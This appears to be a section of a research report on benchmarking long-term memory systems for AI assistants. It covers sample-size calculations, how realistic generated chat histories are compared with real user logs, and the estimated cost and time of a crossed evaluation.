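Storing both the original messages and notes extracted from them could plausibly help, since *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that extracted facts are easier to match to a question but lose detail. But notes can also push useful messages out of the search results. When *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* added summaries to RAW-RAG's index, the system's score on conflicting facts fell from 46% to 27%, while recall hardly changed.

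Testing two other positions requires extra conditions. If long context windows make memory systems unnecessary, a model that reads the whole history should match the best memory system on every question type when the history fills half the window. If recall is the wrong thing to measure, the ranking of the stores should change when testers turn each question into a task.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini at moments when a user had referred to an earlier conversation. Given all the earlier messages, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts involved, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a good reply may need only one fact out of four. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the subject, and 22.2% of replies did.

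### How many questions and histories the test needs

Suppose two systems disagree on 20% of questions and one leads by 5 points. The leader is then the only one to be right on 12.5% of questions, and its rival on 7.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

independent questions, where q is the share on which the systems disagree and d is the lead. With q = 0.20 and d = 0.05, n is about 620.

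With 20 questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the correction used earlier for LoCoMo multiplies the requirement by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The test then needs about 1,800 questions from 90 conversations. Asking more questions about each conversation helps very little:

| Questions per conversation | Questions needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 870 | 174 |
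| 20 | about 1,800 | 90 |
| 100 | about 6,760 | 68 |

At this correlation, a test needs at least 62 conversations, however many questions it includes. LoCoMo and the longest version of BEAM have ten each.

Ninety conversations are enough for one overall comparison, but the predictions concern five question types. If each conversation has four questions of each type, testing a single type needs about 200 conversations. Testing all five gives five chances of a false positive, and a simple correction for this raises the number to about 300. Detecting a five-point interaction takes roughly twice as many conversations as detecting a five-point lead, if the gains from agentic search with the two stores vary independently.

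The 20% disagreement and the 0.1 correlation are assumptions, so testers should measure both in a small pilot. They should calculate the correlation from the difference between the two systems' results.

### Whether generated histories resemble real ones

Language models can write hundreds of long histories with known answers, but the histories may leave out much of what people say to an assistant. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark, prompts a model for an "utterly real chat log" but forbids any mention of drugs, crime, self-harm and several other subjects. The restriction makes the data safe to publish but removes some of the disclosures that an assistant most needs to handle well.

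Real logs have the opposite problem. Suitable data exists, since *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) compares ChatGPT logs with the memory profiles made from them across about 180,000 real conversations. But the study is about health disclosures, which shows why researchers can't simply publish such logs. Jarin and colleagues note that public collections usually have personal information removed, and many memory questions are about names, addresses and account details. They used invented users instead.

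Sumida and colleagues released one of the few long sets of real conversations. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion for four months, in 1,872 sessions. Explicit uses of memory occurred about once in 73 user turns, or fewer than four times per person. These included a user repeating something the system should have known and the system asking about an earlier event. Memory may also help when nobody mentions it. LoCoMo, by contrast, has about one test question for every four turns. If real users need memory much less often than benchmarks suggest, it takes longer to recover the cost of writing notes.

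The study also randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory set-ups. Their average accuracy on existing recall benchmarks ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, but user satisfaction hardly differed between them. Every set-up included a summary of earlier conversations, so the result suggests only that adding detailed recall to a summary made little difference to people keeping a diary.

These conversations can't replace generated ones in the crossed test. Thirty-seven of the 40 participants were women, and the study required everyone to write about 2,000 words a month. At that rate, each participant would write about 11,000 tokens in four months. Even with the replies, most of these histories probably fit easily in a 128,000-token window.

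Real logs could still make the generated histories more realistic. Testers could match the logs on session length and on how often people change their minds, contradict themselves or refer to earlier conversations. They could also check whether the systems rank in the same order on a small set of real histories. To protect users, a company that holds such logs could run the systems itself and publish only the scores, but outsiders could not then check the questions or the marking.

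### What the test would cost

A rough estimate is possible for 90 histories, three lengths, one kind of notes and one read budget of 8,000 tokens. It uses GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens and assumes that output costs six times as much:

| Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the longest histories, which contain the shorter ones | 90 million | $4,300 |
| Writing notes for all three lengths | 120 million to 2.9 billion | $1,000–23,000 |
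| Answering with one search | 130 million | $1,000 |
| Answering with agentic search | 0.8–1.6 billion | $6,000–13,000 |

The range for notes is based on LightMem's and A-Mem's token use, assuming that it grows in proportion to the history and that all tokens are charged at the input price. The range for agentic search is based on Fu and colleagues' measurements on LoCoMo. The total is about $12,000 to $41,000, before any discount for cached text. A cheaper model would reduce the total, and using 300 histories would more than triple it. People also have to check the questions, which would take 300 hours for 1,800 questions at ten minutes each.

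Time may be a greater obstacle than money. The slowest system in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* took 27 hours to store each history. At that speed, storing the 90 longest histories one after another would take about 100 days. Cost already limits smaller studies. He et al., for example, used only 20% of PersonaMem-v2 and 10% of MINT-Eval to save money.

Commercial assistants are harder still to test. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours over two months to run 3,800 automated sessions with five products, totaling about 6 million tokens. Users can switch some memory features on or off, but they can't replace the memory store while keeping the same search method, so only the companies that run the products could do the full crossed test on them.
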